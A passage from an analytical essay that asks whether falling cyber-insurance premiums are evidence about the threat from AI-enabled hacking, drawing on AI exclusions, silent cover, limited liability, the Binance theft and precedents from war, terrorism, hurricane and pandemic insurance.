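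Of the 91 exclusions that Leung and colleagues counted, one Berkley form accounts for 39, and professional liability policies for designers such as architects and engineers account for another 33. Neither group belongs to the ordinary cyber insurance whose rates Marsh tracks. But Leung and colleagues also note that insurers were narrowing the wording of standard cyber policies in 2026, and the law firm Fenwick warns that revised definitions that few customers notice may be reducing cover. An index of rates would not show these changes.

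Some insurers have added AI cover instead. Coalition amended its cyber policies in 2024 to confirm that they cover security failures involving AI and payments that criminals obtain with *deepfakes* (fake recordings or images of real people). These findings give little support to the idea that AI exclusions explain falling cyber premiums. Insurers appear to be charging less while still covering most AI-assisted break-ins at individual companies. Their low prices are therefore evidence about the threat from those attacks, but much weaker evidence about attacks large enough to trigger the caps.

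### Cover that insurers did not mean to sell

Vague wording can also leave an insurer with more risk than it accounted for. About 85% of insured losses from NotPetya came through property policies that did not mention cyberattacks, according to a Swiss Re estimate that Currat and colleagues cite. Insurers had mostly priced those policies for dangers such as fire and storms. Cyber policies paid only about 15% of the insured losses, so even a cyber premium that matched expected claims would have reflected only a small part of what insurers stood to lose.

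Lloyd's responded in 2019 by telling its insurers to state in every policy whether it covered cyber risks. Property insurers elsewhere began to exclude them. In a 2022 test by British regulators, insurers estimated their losses from a cloud failure, a mass theft of data and a worldwide ransomware attack. Silent cover, mostly in liability policies, accounted for about 7% of the total in each case. In Bermuda, a centre of the reinsurance industry, half of the insurance groups still had some silent cyber exposure, according to the regulator.

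Closing these gaps has left some losses that neither property nor cyber insurance covers. If hackers overheat a furnace and the factory burns down, the property insurer may refuse to pay because the cause was a cyberattack, and the cyber insurer may refuse because the damage was physical. Some insurers now sell policies that cover such losses, but the owner has to know to buy one.

AI may be creating silent cover again. Romanosky and Robinson infer that the largest group of American insurers has neither covered nor excluded AI in its policies, which makes disputes more likely. In September 2026, the insurer AXA XL described four possible AI losses, including a fraudulent payment prompted by a deepfake and an outage at a major AI provider. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) points out that AXA XL did not say which part of a customer's insurance would pay for each loss.

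In a study that researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write, according to Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) is silent cover in conventional policies. The study describes these risks as "largely unpriced", according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC sells insurance for AI agents, so it benefits if companies conclude that their existing policies are unreliable.

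Law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) agree in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that existing liability policies already cover much of this risk, but they think the worry is exaggerated. They expect insurers to develop policies that expressly cover AI, as they did for cyber risks. They may be right that customers will mostly get paid, but that would not show that insurers had charged for the risk. Actuaries will raise prices only after claims arrive, and the increase may appear in liability premiums instead of cyber premiums.

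### Losses that no policy covers

Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance covers only about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents. A rough check gives a similar figure. If insurers paid out half of the nearly $15 billion they collected in premiums in 2025, they paid about $7.5 billion in claims. Estimates of total losses range from about $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion a year, so the insured share would be 0.75% at most. These estimates are very uncertain and include harm that few companies would try to insure. But even if the true total were $100 billion, insurance would cover less than a tenth of it.

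Swiss Re estimates that few small businesses have cyber insurance, so premiums mainly reflect the experience of larger companies. Attacks on uninsured businesses could become much more common without affecting the claims on which premiums are based.

Some large companies have no cover either. Hackers forced the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover to stop production for about five weeks in September 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades the severity of attacks, estimated the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, many of them suppliers and dealers. The trade publication The Insurer reported that the carmaker had not completed a purchase of cyber insurance before the attack, so its own losses would have added nothing to cyber insurers' claims. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to help the company support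 its suppliers.

The largest theft of 2026 was also uninsured. On 29 October, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, equal to about two-fifths of what all the world's companies paid for cyber insurance in 2025. The FBI blamed a group linked to North Korea. *Binance’s US$6.3bn hack began with a fake job offer* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Binance had no cyber cover. *바이낸스, 63억 달러 털렸는데 사이버 보험은 없었다* (채, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Wikitree, adds that Binance had reportedly been unable to get any, although it had insurance for its directors.

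AI played a small part in the attack. 채 reports that, according to Binance, an employee downloaded a tampered installer for an AI coding assistant in June, and the hackers later used one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two more employees' computers.

A standard cyber policy would probably have covered little of the theft anyway. According to The Korea Times' *Binance's $6.3 bil. hack* (2026), such policies generally exclude stolen or transferred funds unless the customer has added cover for digital assets. Specialist insurers cover cryptocurrency kept offline, but Christopher Keegan of the broker Brown & Brown noted that they usually exclude theft from wallets connected to the internet, which the hackers stole from.

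Experts disagreed about whether North Korea's role would have affected cover. Marcos Alvarez of the rating agency Morningstar DBRS said in Claims Journal's *Binance $6.3 Billion Heist Prompting Closer Scrutiny By Insurers* (2026) that insurers may dispute or deny a claim when investigators attribute an attack to a state. Alanna McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, pointed out that state sponsorship does not automatically remove cover. McMullin's reading fits the Lloyd's requirement better, because the theft did not stop any country from functioning. The experts Claims Journal consulted said that no available policy was large enough for the loss, even if no exclusion had applied.

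Binance repaid customers from its own money, including a reserve fund of about $1 billion, and said it had replaced about 95% of the missing funds. The blockchain analysis firm Elliptic reported that companies and authorities had frozen or seized about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, so the final loss may be much smaller than $6.3 billion. After the attack, insurers expected to ask other cryptocurrency companies harder questions at renewal, but Jacqueline Quintal, who leads Marsh's work on digital assets, did not expect a material change in prices.

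## Limited liability and losses too large to be paid

Binance had enough money to repay its customers. When a company cannot cover a loss, limited liability leaves the unpaid part with other people, and the company's owners have little financial reason to prepare for that part. The premiums that insurers charge and customers are willing to pay therefore do not reflect some of the largest possible losses.

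### What an insurer's owners count

Let X be an insurer's total claims in a year and A its assets, including the premiums it has collected. The owners pay whichever is smaller, so their expected cost is:

E[min(X, A)] = E[X] − E[max(X − A, 0)]

E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. E[X] is the full expected claims, and the last term is the expected shortfall.

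Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers and $1 billion in assets. Each year there is a 1% chance that a single attack costs every customer $500,000. Claims from the attack would be $5 billion, so expected claims are $50 million a year, or $5,000 a customer. But the owners can lose only $1 billion, so their expected loss is $10 million a year, or $1,000 a customer.

The shortfall exists because the attack hits every customer at once. If each customer instead had a separate 1% chance of losing $500,000, expected claims would still be $50 million. But the insurer would pay about 100 claims in a typical year and almost never more than 140, far fewer than the 2,000 that would use up its assets. Its owners would have to charge the full $5,000. Cyber insurers face more shared risk than most because their customers depend on the same suppliers. Currat and colleagues note that three companies provide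 over 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure, and that each had a significant outage in 2025.

The table varies the damage and keeps the 1% chance.

| Loss per customer | Total claims | Expected claims | Owners' expected cost | Owners' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $500 million | $5 million | $5 million | 100% |
| $100,000 | $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 100% |
| $500,000 | $5 billion | $50 million | $10 million | 20% |
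| $5 million | $50 billion | $500 million | $10 million | 2% |

Once claims pass $1 billion, the attack can become fifty times as destructive without raising the premium the owners need. They would charge more if the attack became more likely, but not enough to cover the rise in expected claims. If the chance of the $5 billion attack doubled, expected claims would rise by $50 million and the owners' expected cost by $10 million.

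### Why customers may not mind

A well-informed customer would pay less for a policy from a weak insurer. After the $5 billion attack, this insurer could pay only 20 cents on the dollar, so its policy is worth $4,000 a year less than one from an insurer certain to pay in full. If all customers allowed for this, the weak insurer would gain nothing by charging $4,000 less.

Guaranty funds give customers less reason to care whether their insurer can pay. American states run these funds to pay claims against failed insurers, and recover the money from the remaining insurers. Harrington and Danzon (1994), in *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets*, point out that an insurer's contribution does not depend on how risky it is, so careful insurers pay for reckless ones. However, most funds pay at most a few hundred thousand dollars a claim, and many exclude large companies. They could make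 a dental practice indifferent to its insurer's finances, but not a manufacturer with a $5 million policy limit.

Larger companies may hope for help from the government instead. Economists call the resulting carelessness *charity hazard*. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that governments cannot credibly promise to refuse help after a major disaster. The British loan guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers probably encouraged companies to expect such help. If customers in the example expected the government to pay half of whatever the insurer could not, the weak insurer's policy would be worth only $2,000 less than the strong one's. If they expected it to pay everything the insurer could not, they would take the cheapest quote.

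The United States has considered a formal scheme for years. The Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency began a joint assessment in June 2022 (Treasury Department, 2024). By late 2023 the Treasury had reached a "tentative conclusion" that federal support should concentrate on catastrophes (Claims Journal, *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Warranted With Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2023). In 2025 the research organisation RAND was still arguing for exploring the options (Livesay, *RAND proposes federal cyber insurance data repository*, 2025). The existing terrorism backstop, which expires at the end of 2027, covers a cyberattack only if the government certifies it as terrorism. In May 2026 FDD, the think tank that wants a separate cyber reinsurance programme, told the Treasury that terrorism was probably a fraction of the cyber risk companies want to insure.

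Several European countries have similar arrangements. Currat and colleagues list a British pool that has covered physical damage from cyberterrorism since 2018, a French one with unlimited state support, and German and Dutch ones that also cover non-physical damage. These pools exist to cover terrorism, so they would probably not help victims of an ordinary criminal gang.

A government programme that charged according to risk would put a visible price on losses that private premiums leave out, which an unspoken hope of rescue does not do. Currat and colleagues warn that a rescue funded entirely by the government after the event would also weaken companies' reasons to protect themselves, and they want governments to state how much risk they will bear.

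### Do insurers with little to lose cut prices?

Harrington and Danzon tested this idea on American general liability insurance, which pays when someone sues a company over an injury or damage. Prices fell in the early 1980s and rose sharply in 1985 and 1986. Industry analysts blamed the largest insurer failures of those years on deliberate or irresponsible underpricing.

Harrington and Danzon compared two explanations for low prices. Some insurers may have gambled because their owners had little to lose. Others may have underestimated their claims, especially newcomers, who were more prone to the winner's curse. In either case, sounder insurers might cut their own prices to keep customers, because losing a customer also means losing years of profitable renewals. A few cheap insurers can therefore lower prices across a market for a while.

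The researchers had no prices for identical policies, so they used two indirect measures of underpricing. The first was how much each insurer raised its estimate of a year's claims over the following five years, since an insurer that had hidden its underpricing behind a low estimate would have to raise it as claims came in. The second was the growth of its premiums after reinsurance, since low prices should attract customers. If a trait such as inexperience led to underpricing, insurers with that trait should show both larger upward revisions and faster growth. The data covered about 240 insurers a year from 1980 to 1982.

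Insurers that relied more on reinsurance had larger revisions and faster growth in all three years, and most of these relationships were statistically significant. Harrington and Danzon suggest that reinsurance helped reckless insurers hide their growth, because regulators looked mainly at what an insurer owed after reinsurance. *Mutual* insurers, which belong to their customers and have less reason to gamble, revised their estimates by 14 to 37 percentage points less than insurers with shareholders and grew 3 to 13 points more slowly. Newcomers sometimes grew faster but did not have larger revisions, and they held less than 4% of the market. The results therefore support weak incentives as an explanation more than inexperience.

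The evidence has weaknesses. Neither higher debt nor riskier investments predicted underpricing, although both should also have made insurers more inclined to gamble. Insurers with riskier customers may have bought more reinsurance for good reasons, although that would not explain their faster growth. The main tests also left out insurers that failed within five years, the ones most likely to have gambled, though further tests suggested that this made little difference. Harrington's later *Crises in medical malpractice insurance* is more cautious, and says that insurers' differing information could explain some of the excessive price-cutting in liability insurance.

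Limited liability also can't explain most of insurers' errors in those years. The average insurer raised its estimate of 1980 claims by 19%, and of 1982 claims by 39%. Harrington and Danzon attribute errors that large to a change in claims that surprised the whole industry, including cautious insurers. Weak incentives help explain why some insurers charged less than others.

Cyber insurers pass on so much of their business that heavy use of reinsurance is weak evidence of recklessness in this market. Cyber claims also tend to arrive sooner than product liability claims, which took an average of five years or more to pay, so underpricing could stay hidden for years. A ransomware victim needs help the same week. But faster claims do not reveal underpricing of rare attacks. An insurer that charges nothing to cover a one-in-100-year attack will probably be more profitable for decades than rivals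 that charge for that risk.

### What holds the effect back

European solvency rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If the insurer in the example accepted that the $5 billion attack had a 1% chance, it would need far more than $1 billion in capital, so it would have to raise more or sell less cover. This is a strong objection when the probability of the danger is known.

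However, the probability of an unprecedented attack is a matter of judgement. If the insurer put it at 0.4%, or once in 250 years, the rule would not require capital for it. Expected claims would be $20 million a year, and the owners would take into account only $4 million of that. The owners would profit from choosing the lower probability. After its 2022 stress test, the British regulator urged insurers to develop a consensus on how likely its cyber scenarios were.

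Owners also lose future profits if their company fails. If these were worth $500 million, the owners in the example would lose $1.5 billion and count an expected loss of $15 million, less than a third of expected claims. They would count the full $50 million only if future profits were worth $4 billion. Many large insurers are worth far more than that, and cyber insurance is a small part of their business. An insurer with $20 billion in capital could pay the $5 billion in claims, so it would have to charge for that risk. Limited liability should therefore distort prices mainly at smaller specialists, although their prices can push larger competitors to charge less.

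Large reinsurers can balance a bad cyber year against good years for hurricanes and earthquakes, but the caps in their contracts limit how much they pay towards cyber claims. In Gen Re's example of the corrupted coding assistant, reinsurers would pay $225 million towards about $8 billion of claims. If the insurer had $1 billion of its own, its customers would receive about 15 cents on the dollar.

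The insurer could avoid bankruptcy by using Gen Re's sub-limit of $100,000 a policy, because an attack on all 10,000 customers would then cost it at most $1 billion. Its owners would take all covered claims into account, but the premium would still leave out losses above the sub-limit, just as it would leave out losses that a bankrupt insurer couldn't pay.

Insurers have sometimes priced rare disasters well. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how American nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of reactor operation. This proved much more accurate than an official estimate at the time of once in 20,000 years. The insurers worked through a shared pool, so no optimistic rival could undercut them, and coverage limits kept their losses small enough to pay. Their prices were informative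 about how often accidents would happen, but not about how much harm the worst accident could do to people outside the plant.

### Companies that could do more harm than they can pay for

Policyholders have limited liability too. Suppose a small software supplier has $20 million in assets and a 1% chance each year that hackers will corrupt one of its updates, making it liable for $200 million of damage to its customers. Full insurance would cost at least $2 million a year. Without insurance, the owners would expect to lose 1% of $20 million, or $200,000 a year. Nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

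In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) called a party *judgment proof* if it could not pay everything a court might order it to pay. He showed that owners of a judgment-proof firm will buy no cover if they care only about their average outcome. Cautious owners will buy it only if the firm's assets exceed a critical level. If we represent caution in a common way, by measuring the owners' satisfaction as the square root of their wealth, the supplier would need about $100 million in assets before full cover was worth buying.

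A $20 million policy would not save the supplier from bankruptcy after this attack, because it would still owe $180 million. The supplier might buy such a policy to cover smaller lawsuits, but it has little reason to buy much more coverage. Its premium would therefore barely reflect the harm it could do. Its customers' premiums might reflect some of that harm if their policies covered a supplier's failure.

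The government could make the supplier buy full cover, so that its premium reflected the $200 million. Shavell warns that this can backfire when insurers cannot see how careful their customers are, because a fully insured company has less to lose from being careless. Cyber insurers have this difficulty. Shavell (2005) adds in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such requirements can keep companies with few assets out of worthwhile activities.

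Trout (2025) examined whether AI developers are judgment proof by asking if they could pay a $20 billion liability, roughly the most insurance he thinks one company could buy. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft clearly could. On their finances in mid-2025, many of the start-ups plausibly could not. He was unsure about Anthropic and OpenAI, which might have been able to raise the money from investors. He concluded, to his surprise, that inability to pay was not the main reason developers might take too little care. He put more weight on the race for market share and the incentive to let competitors pay for safety research.

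The largest start-ups have grown since then. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026, so a $20 billion bill would probably be less dangerous to them now. But Trout based that figure on what insurers can cover, and the possible harm may be much larger. Leader's Edge's *Backstopping Losses* cites official American estimates that a single severe cyber incident could cost between $2.8 billion and $1 trillion.

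Developers' premiums are unlikely to reveal much about losses too large to be paid. Trout reported in January 2026 that insurers were reluctant to provide multibillion-dollar cover for OpenAI and Anthropic. He expects major developers to rely on *captives*, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent companies, as Google and Microsoft already do. The parent pays the premium to its own subsidiary, so the price does not reflect an outside judgement of the risk. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance and favours a shared industry insurer, but these points do not depend on that proposal.

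### How large an event has to be

NotPetya led to about $3 billion in insured losses, which insurers could absorb. Trout cites a 2023 estimate from Coalition that the worst year in 250 would cost American insurers $30 billion. That is about 3% of the $1.1 trillion in surplus capital held by American property and casualty insurers, though they also need that capital for hurricanes and other claims. A few specialist cyber insurers might fail in such a year, but most customers would be paid. For events with up to a few tens of billions of dollars in insured claims, limited liability is therefore a minor reason for low premiums, and competition and policy wording matter more.

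Limited liability matters more for events with hundreds of billions of dollars in claims. Limits and exclusions would remove many of those claims, but the rest could exceed the assets of many insurers at once. Even if insurers believed that such an event had become much more likely, their owners would need only a small increase in premiums to compensate them for the added risk.

A collapse in which nobody pays any claims could even make insurance slightly cheaper. Suppose AI attacks had a 2% chance each year of destroying the financial system before the insurer had paid anything. The insurer would never pay what it owed the manufacturer after such a collapse, so its expected claim payments would fall from $100,000 to $98,000. The insurer's owners would lose their capital whether or not they had sold the policy, so they would have no reason to charge for that loss. The manufacturer would have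 no reason to pay extra either, because the policy would be worthless in a collapse.

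## How fast premiums moved for war, terrorism and hurricanes

US cyber rates took about nine months to rise noticeably after ransomware losses began to climb. Insurers of other risks have reacted faster in some cases and more slowly in others. In 2026 the price of war cover for ships in the Persian Gulf rose about fivefold over a weekend. Before 2001, most American insurers covered terrorism without charging separately for it. How quickly premiums moved depended largely on the contracts and on how easily insurers could see the losses.

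### War cover for ships in the Gulf

Shipowners insure against war separately from storms and collisions. They buy an annual war policy and pay an additional premium for each voyage into an area that a committee of London underwriters lists as high-risk. The additional premium is a percentage of the ship's value. It typically covers seven days, and insurers review their rates every 24 hours, according to MarineLink's *Oil Tanker Insurance Triples Amidst Global Shipping Tensions* (2026).

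Insurers can also cancel war cover at a few days' notice and offer new terms. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026), which represents insurers at Lloyd's, explains that this keeps premiums close to nothing in peacetime. At the same rate, a year's cover for a family car would cost less than £1. Because insurers can reprice so quickly, they have little reason to charge in advance for a danger that might arise later. War premiums therefore respond quickly to current danger but are a poor guide to future danger.

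In the last week of February 2026, additional premiums for the Gulf were mostly 0.15% to 0.25% of a ship's value, according to Lloyd's List's *US, UK and Israeli ships charged three times more than others*. There were warning signs, including a military build-up in the region and fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, when S&P Global's *Insurance rates jump in Middle East conflict zones amid Iran-Israel attacks* (2025) put the Gulf rate at 0.2%. If anything, rates had fallen slightly since then, because insurers had more capacity than they could use. They competed on price even though some underwriters thought war insurance had lost money in 2025, after Houthi militants in Yemen destroyed several ships in the Red Sea.

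An underwriter could have quoted the same 0.2% as everybody else and still thought there was a 50% chance of war within a year. That is only about a 1.3% chance in any one week. If a wartime voyage carried a 2% chance of losing the ship, the risk of war would have justified adding less than 0.03 percentage points to the rate.

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on Saturday 28 February.

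| Date in 2026 | Quotes for seven days, as a share of the ship's value |
|---|---|
| Last week of February | 0.15–0.25% |
| 2 March | About 1%, but 1.5–3% through the Strait of Hormuz |
| 10 March | 2.5–7.5% |
| 27 March | About 1% |
| Some weeks before 22 July | 1–3% |
| 22 July | 7.5–10% through the strait |
| 24 September | 6–9% through the strait |

Saul and Jones (2026) reported the first jump for Reuters in *Mideast Gulf ship insurance costs soar as US-Iran war escalates, say sources*, and their figures agree with those from Lloyd's List. The quotes for 10 March come from Insurance Day's *Gulf war risk premiums top double-digit millions of dollars per trip*. Those for 27 March come from Mohindru (2026), *War risk insurance cost off highs but still elevated in Persian Gulf*, and those for July from S&P Global's *Middle East shipping insurance costs rise on Hormuz risks* (2026). The September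 range comes from MarineLink. Nobody publishes the rates owners finally agree to, and quotes varied widely. On about 11 March, some underwriters wanted 10% for the riskiest ships while others still offered 0.8% for ships well away from the fighting.

Even after the bombing began, specialists did not foresee how much premiums would rise. Dylan Mortimer, who handles war insurance for ships at Marsh, at first expected increases of 25% to 50% unless someone attacked merchant ships directly. *Marine Insurers Cancel War Risk Cover as Iran Conflict Escalates* (Chow, 2026) reported his forecast and that the conflict had already damaged at least three tankers. Four days later, Mortimer put rates at 1% to 1.5%, at least four times the February level, according to Insurance Journal's *Maritime Insurance Premiums Surge as Iran Conflict Widens* (2026).

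Some insurers also withdrew cover. Several shipowners' liability clubs, which are insurers owned by their members, gave notice on 1 March that war cover in the Gulf would end on 5 March. One of them, Skuld, said that reinsurers were pulling back at short notice, according to Argus Media. Lloyd's List explains that these notices applied to liability cover for companies that charter ships, and that most clubs planned to sell the cover back for an extra charge. Saul and Jones found that most underwriters were refusing to quote for the strait on the first Monday. The following week, however, 88% of the insurers who answered a Lloyd's Market Association survey were still willing to insure the hulls of international ships against war. The association has an interest in showing that its members kept offering cover, but the high quotes in March support its account.

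The attacks on ships explain the rise in July better than a lack of capital does. Marcus Baker of Marsh told S&P Global that the market could have insured a typical ship in the strait 25 times over. Between 13 and 20 July, attackers hit eight ships. If 10 to 16 ships a day crossed the strait that week, as they did on 20 and 21 July, between 6% and 10% of crossings ended in a hit. Insurers were quoting 7.5% to 10%. A damaged ship usually costs insurers less than a lost one, so the quotes probably included a generous margin, but insurers were clearly responding to the danger.

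War-risk premiums also varied by ship. In September the Houthis threatened only vessels linked to Saudi Arabia. Quotes were about 3% for tankers calling at the Saudi port of Yanbu, but 0.2% to 0.3% for tankers with no Saudi connection crossing the same sea. Cyber underwriters have no comparable way of knowing whom hackers will target.

### Terrorism before and after 2001

Before 11 September 2001, most American commercial policies covered damage from any cause they did not exclude, and few excluded terrorism. Insurers thought such causes too unlikely to affect premiums, according to *Terrorism Losses and All* (2012). They had some warning in 1993, when terrorists exploded a truck bomb under the World Trade Center and a bomb at the NatWest Tower in London cost insurers $900 million, the largest insured terrorism loss until 2001, according to Actuarial Review (2026), the Casualty Actuarial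 Society's magazine. Some European insurers then excluded terrorism or charged for it, but most American insurers did neither.

Airports were an exception, because they bought liability cover that named war and terrorism. Knorr (2001), then Chicago's chief financial officer, told the Senate that the city had paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of this cover for its two airports, and that the insurer cancelled it after the attacks. An article in the legal database vLex reports that $150 million of cover for O'Hare, the larger airport, then cost $7 million. The rate rose from $167 to about $46,700 per million dollars of cover, a 280-fold increase. Covering one full loss would have taken 6,000 years of premiums at the old rate and 21 years at the new one.

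The danger surely did not rise 280-fold that autumn. The hijackers had been in the United States for months, so the old rate was lowest relative to the danger just before the attack. The new rate reflected fear and a shortage of willing insurers as much as any estimate of the risk. Kunreuther (2005) notes in *Terrorism Insurance 2005* that the few reinsurers still offering terrorism cover charged very high prices.

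Ordinary commercial insurers took longer to respond. They first asked Congress for federal reinsurance, then turned to terrorism exclusions when Congress adjourned in December without passing a bill. NAIC endorsed standard wording for these on 21 December 2001, and 45 states approved it, according to IRMI's *The ISO Terrorism Exclusions*. Insurers still had to cover terrorism in workers' compensation, which pays for injuries at work whatever the cause. More than half the states also required fire policies to use an old standard form that did not allow the exclusion.

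Actuarial Review puts the rise in commercial rates after the September 11 attacks at around 20%. The attacks cost insurers about $40 billion, and American property and casualty insurers made their first annual loss since at least 1975. But American Academy of Actuaries (2002) cites a survey in which premiums for some products had been rising since 1998, after nearly a decade of decline, so part of the 20% was a correction that had begun before the attacks.

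Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. The government agreed to share insured losses of up to $100 billion a year, and commercial insurers had to offer terrorism cover. The law also cancelled existing exclusions for the attacks it covered, according to Verisk's *ISO Files Insurance Policy Forms and Rules Insurers Can Use*. An insurer could restore an exclusion only if the customer agreed in writing or did not pay the extra premium, according to a State of Connecticut bulletin. Fourteen months after the September 11 attacks, many American companies saw a separate price for terrorism cover for the first time. Insurers paid nothing in advance for the government's support, so even this price left out part of the risk.

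### Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami in August 1992 and cost insurers about $16 billion, a record until 2001. About ten insurers failed, most of them small companies with many customers in Florida.

Before Hurricane Andrew, insurers based their hurricane charges largely on storm losses from the previous few decades. No major hurricane had struck the Miami area since 1965, and Florida's population had more than doubled in the meantime. A storm with a one-in-50 chance of occurring each year has a 55% chance of not appearing in a 30-year record. The industry knew larger losses were possible. In 1986 an insurers' research council had published a study of how companies would cope with two $7 billion hurricanes, and Andrew alone cost more than the two combined.

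Karen Clark, who had founded one of the first companies to build catastrophe models, told clients within hours of Hurricane Andrew that losses could exceed $13 billion. Many insurers thought the figure far too high. After the claims came in, insurers and reinsurers widely adopted such models. Homeowners' premiums in Florida rose gradually over several years, partly because the state had to approve increases and limited how many customers insurers could drop.

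Hurricanes were about as dangerous in 1993 as in 1991, so the rise in premiums came from what insurers had learned and from the capital they had lost. The economists Kenneth Froot and Paul O'Connell tried to separate the two causes using a large set of catastrophe reinsurance contracts from 1970 to 1994. They found that prices rose while insurers bought less reinsurance. If the main change had been that everyone thought storms were more dangerous, insurers would have wanted more reinsurance, raising both its price and the amount sold. Froot and O'Connell concluded that scarce capital mattered more than revised estimates of losses. They also found that reinsurers generally charged more than expected claims, especially after large disasters.

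Investors founded several new reinsurers in Bermuda within about a year of Hurricane Andrew, and catastrophe reinsurance then became cheaper for most of the rest of the decade. In 2001 the meteorologist Stanley Goldenberg and colleagues reported that major Atlantic hurricanes had been two and a half times as frequent from 1995 to 2000 as in the previous 24 years. Relatively few of them hit the American coast at full force, so reinsurers saw little reason in their claims to reverse the price cuts. Anyone who took the falling prices as a forecast would have missed the increase in major hurricanes. This is the closest precedent for falling cyber rates, although nobody has shown that hacking by AI has grown as steeply.

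### Business interruption in the pandemic

Insurers had a warning about pandemics in 2003, when the SARS virus emptied hotels in Asia. The hotel group Mandarin Oriental collected about $16 million from its business-interruption insurance, which replaces income lost while a company cannot operate. In 2006 an organisation that is now part of Verisk introduced a standard exclusion for losses caused by viruses and bacteria.

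When governments closed businesses in March 2020, virus exclusions were already common. The NAIC found that 83% of American policies with business-interruption cover excluded viruses and 98% required physical damage to property. American courts mostly sided with insurers. British policies varied more, and some covered closures caused by a notifiable disease nearby. The UK Supreme Court ruled largely for policyholders in January 2021.

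Insurers had responded to SARS by changing the wording of their policies, so a business owner watching premiums between 2006 and 2020 would have learned nothing about the risk of a pandemic. After 2020, insurers added exclusions for contagious diseases to many policies that had not mentioned such diseases. Cyber insurers similarly excluded some state-backed attacks.

A few customers bought explicit pandemic cover. The Wimbledon tennis tournament reportedly paid about $2 million a year for 17 years and expected to collect around $141 million when organisers cancelled the 2020 event. At that rate, premiums would cover one such payout about every 70 years. The price may have been reasonable, but it was set in a private contract and did not feed into any index.

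### When insurers charge extra for not knowing

Premiums can also overstate a danger. In a survey published in 1993 by Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and Jacqueline Meszaros, professional underwriters priced hypothetical risks such as earthquake damage. In the clearest version of each case, experts agreed on the chance of a loss and on its size. In other versions they disagreed about the chance, the size was uncertain, or both. The best estimates were the same throughout, so an underwriter who cared only about expected claims would have charged the same price for every version. When both the chance and the size were unclear, underwriters charged roughly 1.4 to 1.8 times as much as in the clearest version.

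A charge of that size would raise the manufacturer's premium from $200,000 to between $280,000 and $360,000 with no change in expected claims. So if AI had made underwriters much less sure of their estimates, cyber premiums should have risen even if the average forecast stayed the same. Instead they fell, which strengthens the sceptics' case because it suggests that insurers don't find next year's claims much harder to predict than last year's.

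The underwriters in the survey, however, named prices without having to compete for customers. In a competitive market, insurers can keep adding a large charge for uncertainty only when most of them have the same doubt at the same time or have little capital to spare, as after the attacks of 2001. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan observe that when damage could be unprecedented, private insurers may also restrict cover severely or refuse to offer it, in which case there is no premium to measure.

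### Where cyber insurance fits

Like attacks on ships, ordinary hacks happen often enough for insurers to count them, and most victims make a claim soon afterwards. But insurers can rarely cancel a cyber policy before its year is up, so a lasting rise in ordinary hacks should raise premiums within a year or two, more slowly than missile attacks did in the Gulf.

A single cyberattack on thousands of companies would be more like Hurricane Andrew or the September 11 attacks, because insurers have no recent claims to use in pricing it. In all four of the other cases, prices or policy wording changed most sharply after the losses began.

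| Case | Length of cover | Can insurers cancel early? | Can insurers see losses? | Do losses strike together? | Explicit cover? | Capital beforehand | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf shipping, 2026 | Seven days, on top of an annual policy | Yes, within days | Yes, within hours | Partly | Yes | Plentiful | Fivefold rise in two days |
| US terrorism, 2001 | Usually a year | Rarely, except for some liability cover | Yes, but very rare | Yes | Rarely | Tightening | Exclusions within months, separate price after 14 months |
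| Hurricane Andrew, 1992 | A year | Rarely | Yes, but rare | Yes | Yes, priced from short records | Too thin at small Florida insurers | Rises over several years |
| Pandemic, 2020 | A year | Rarely | Yes, but very rare | Yes, worldwide | Seldom; most US policies excluded it | Plentiful | Wording changed, with little sign in price |
| Cyber, 2026 | A year | Rarely | Mostly, but not whether AI was involved | Rarely for ordinary break-ins, yes for shared software | Yes, with caps on widespread attacks | Plentiful | After ransomware, three quarters to a noticeable rise and eight to the peak |

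## How much a falling premium should change one's estimate of the threat

A falling rate is evidence of a small threat only so far as rates are likelier to fall when the threat is small than when it is large. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, turns this into a calculation:

odds of a large threat afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if the threat is large ÷ chance of it if the threat is small)

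Here, a large threat means that AI will multiply the damage from hacking several times over within a few years, and a small threat means that it won't. A reader who considers the two equally likely starts with odds of 1 to 1. The probabilities below are illustrations, because cyber insurance has too short a history to measure them.

### The same fall, early and late

Suppose the threat is equally likely to be large or small, and that rates have a 0.6 chance of falling in a given year if it is small. They could still rise in that case, for instance after hurricanes had used up reinsurers' capital. If the threat is large but has not yet led to claims, the chance of a fall might be 0.5, slightly lower because some underwriters would act on the warnings. After a fall, the odds of a large threat are 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83 to 1, so its probability drops from 50% to about 45%.

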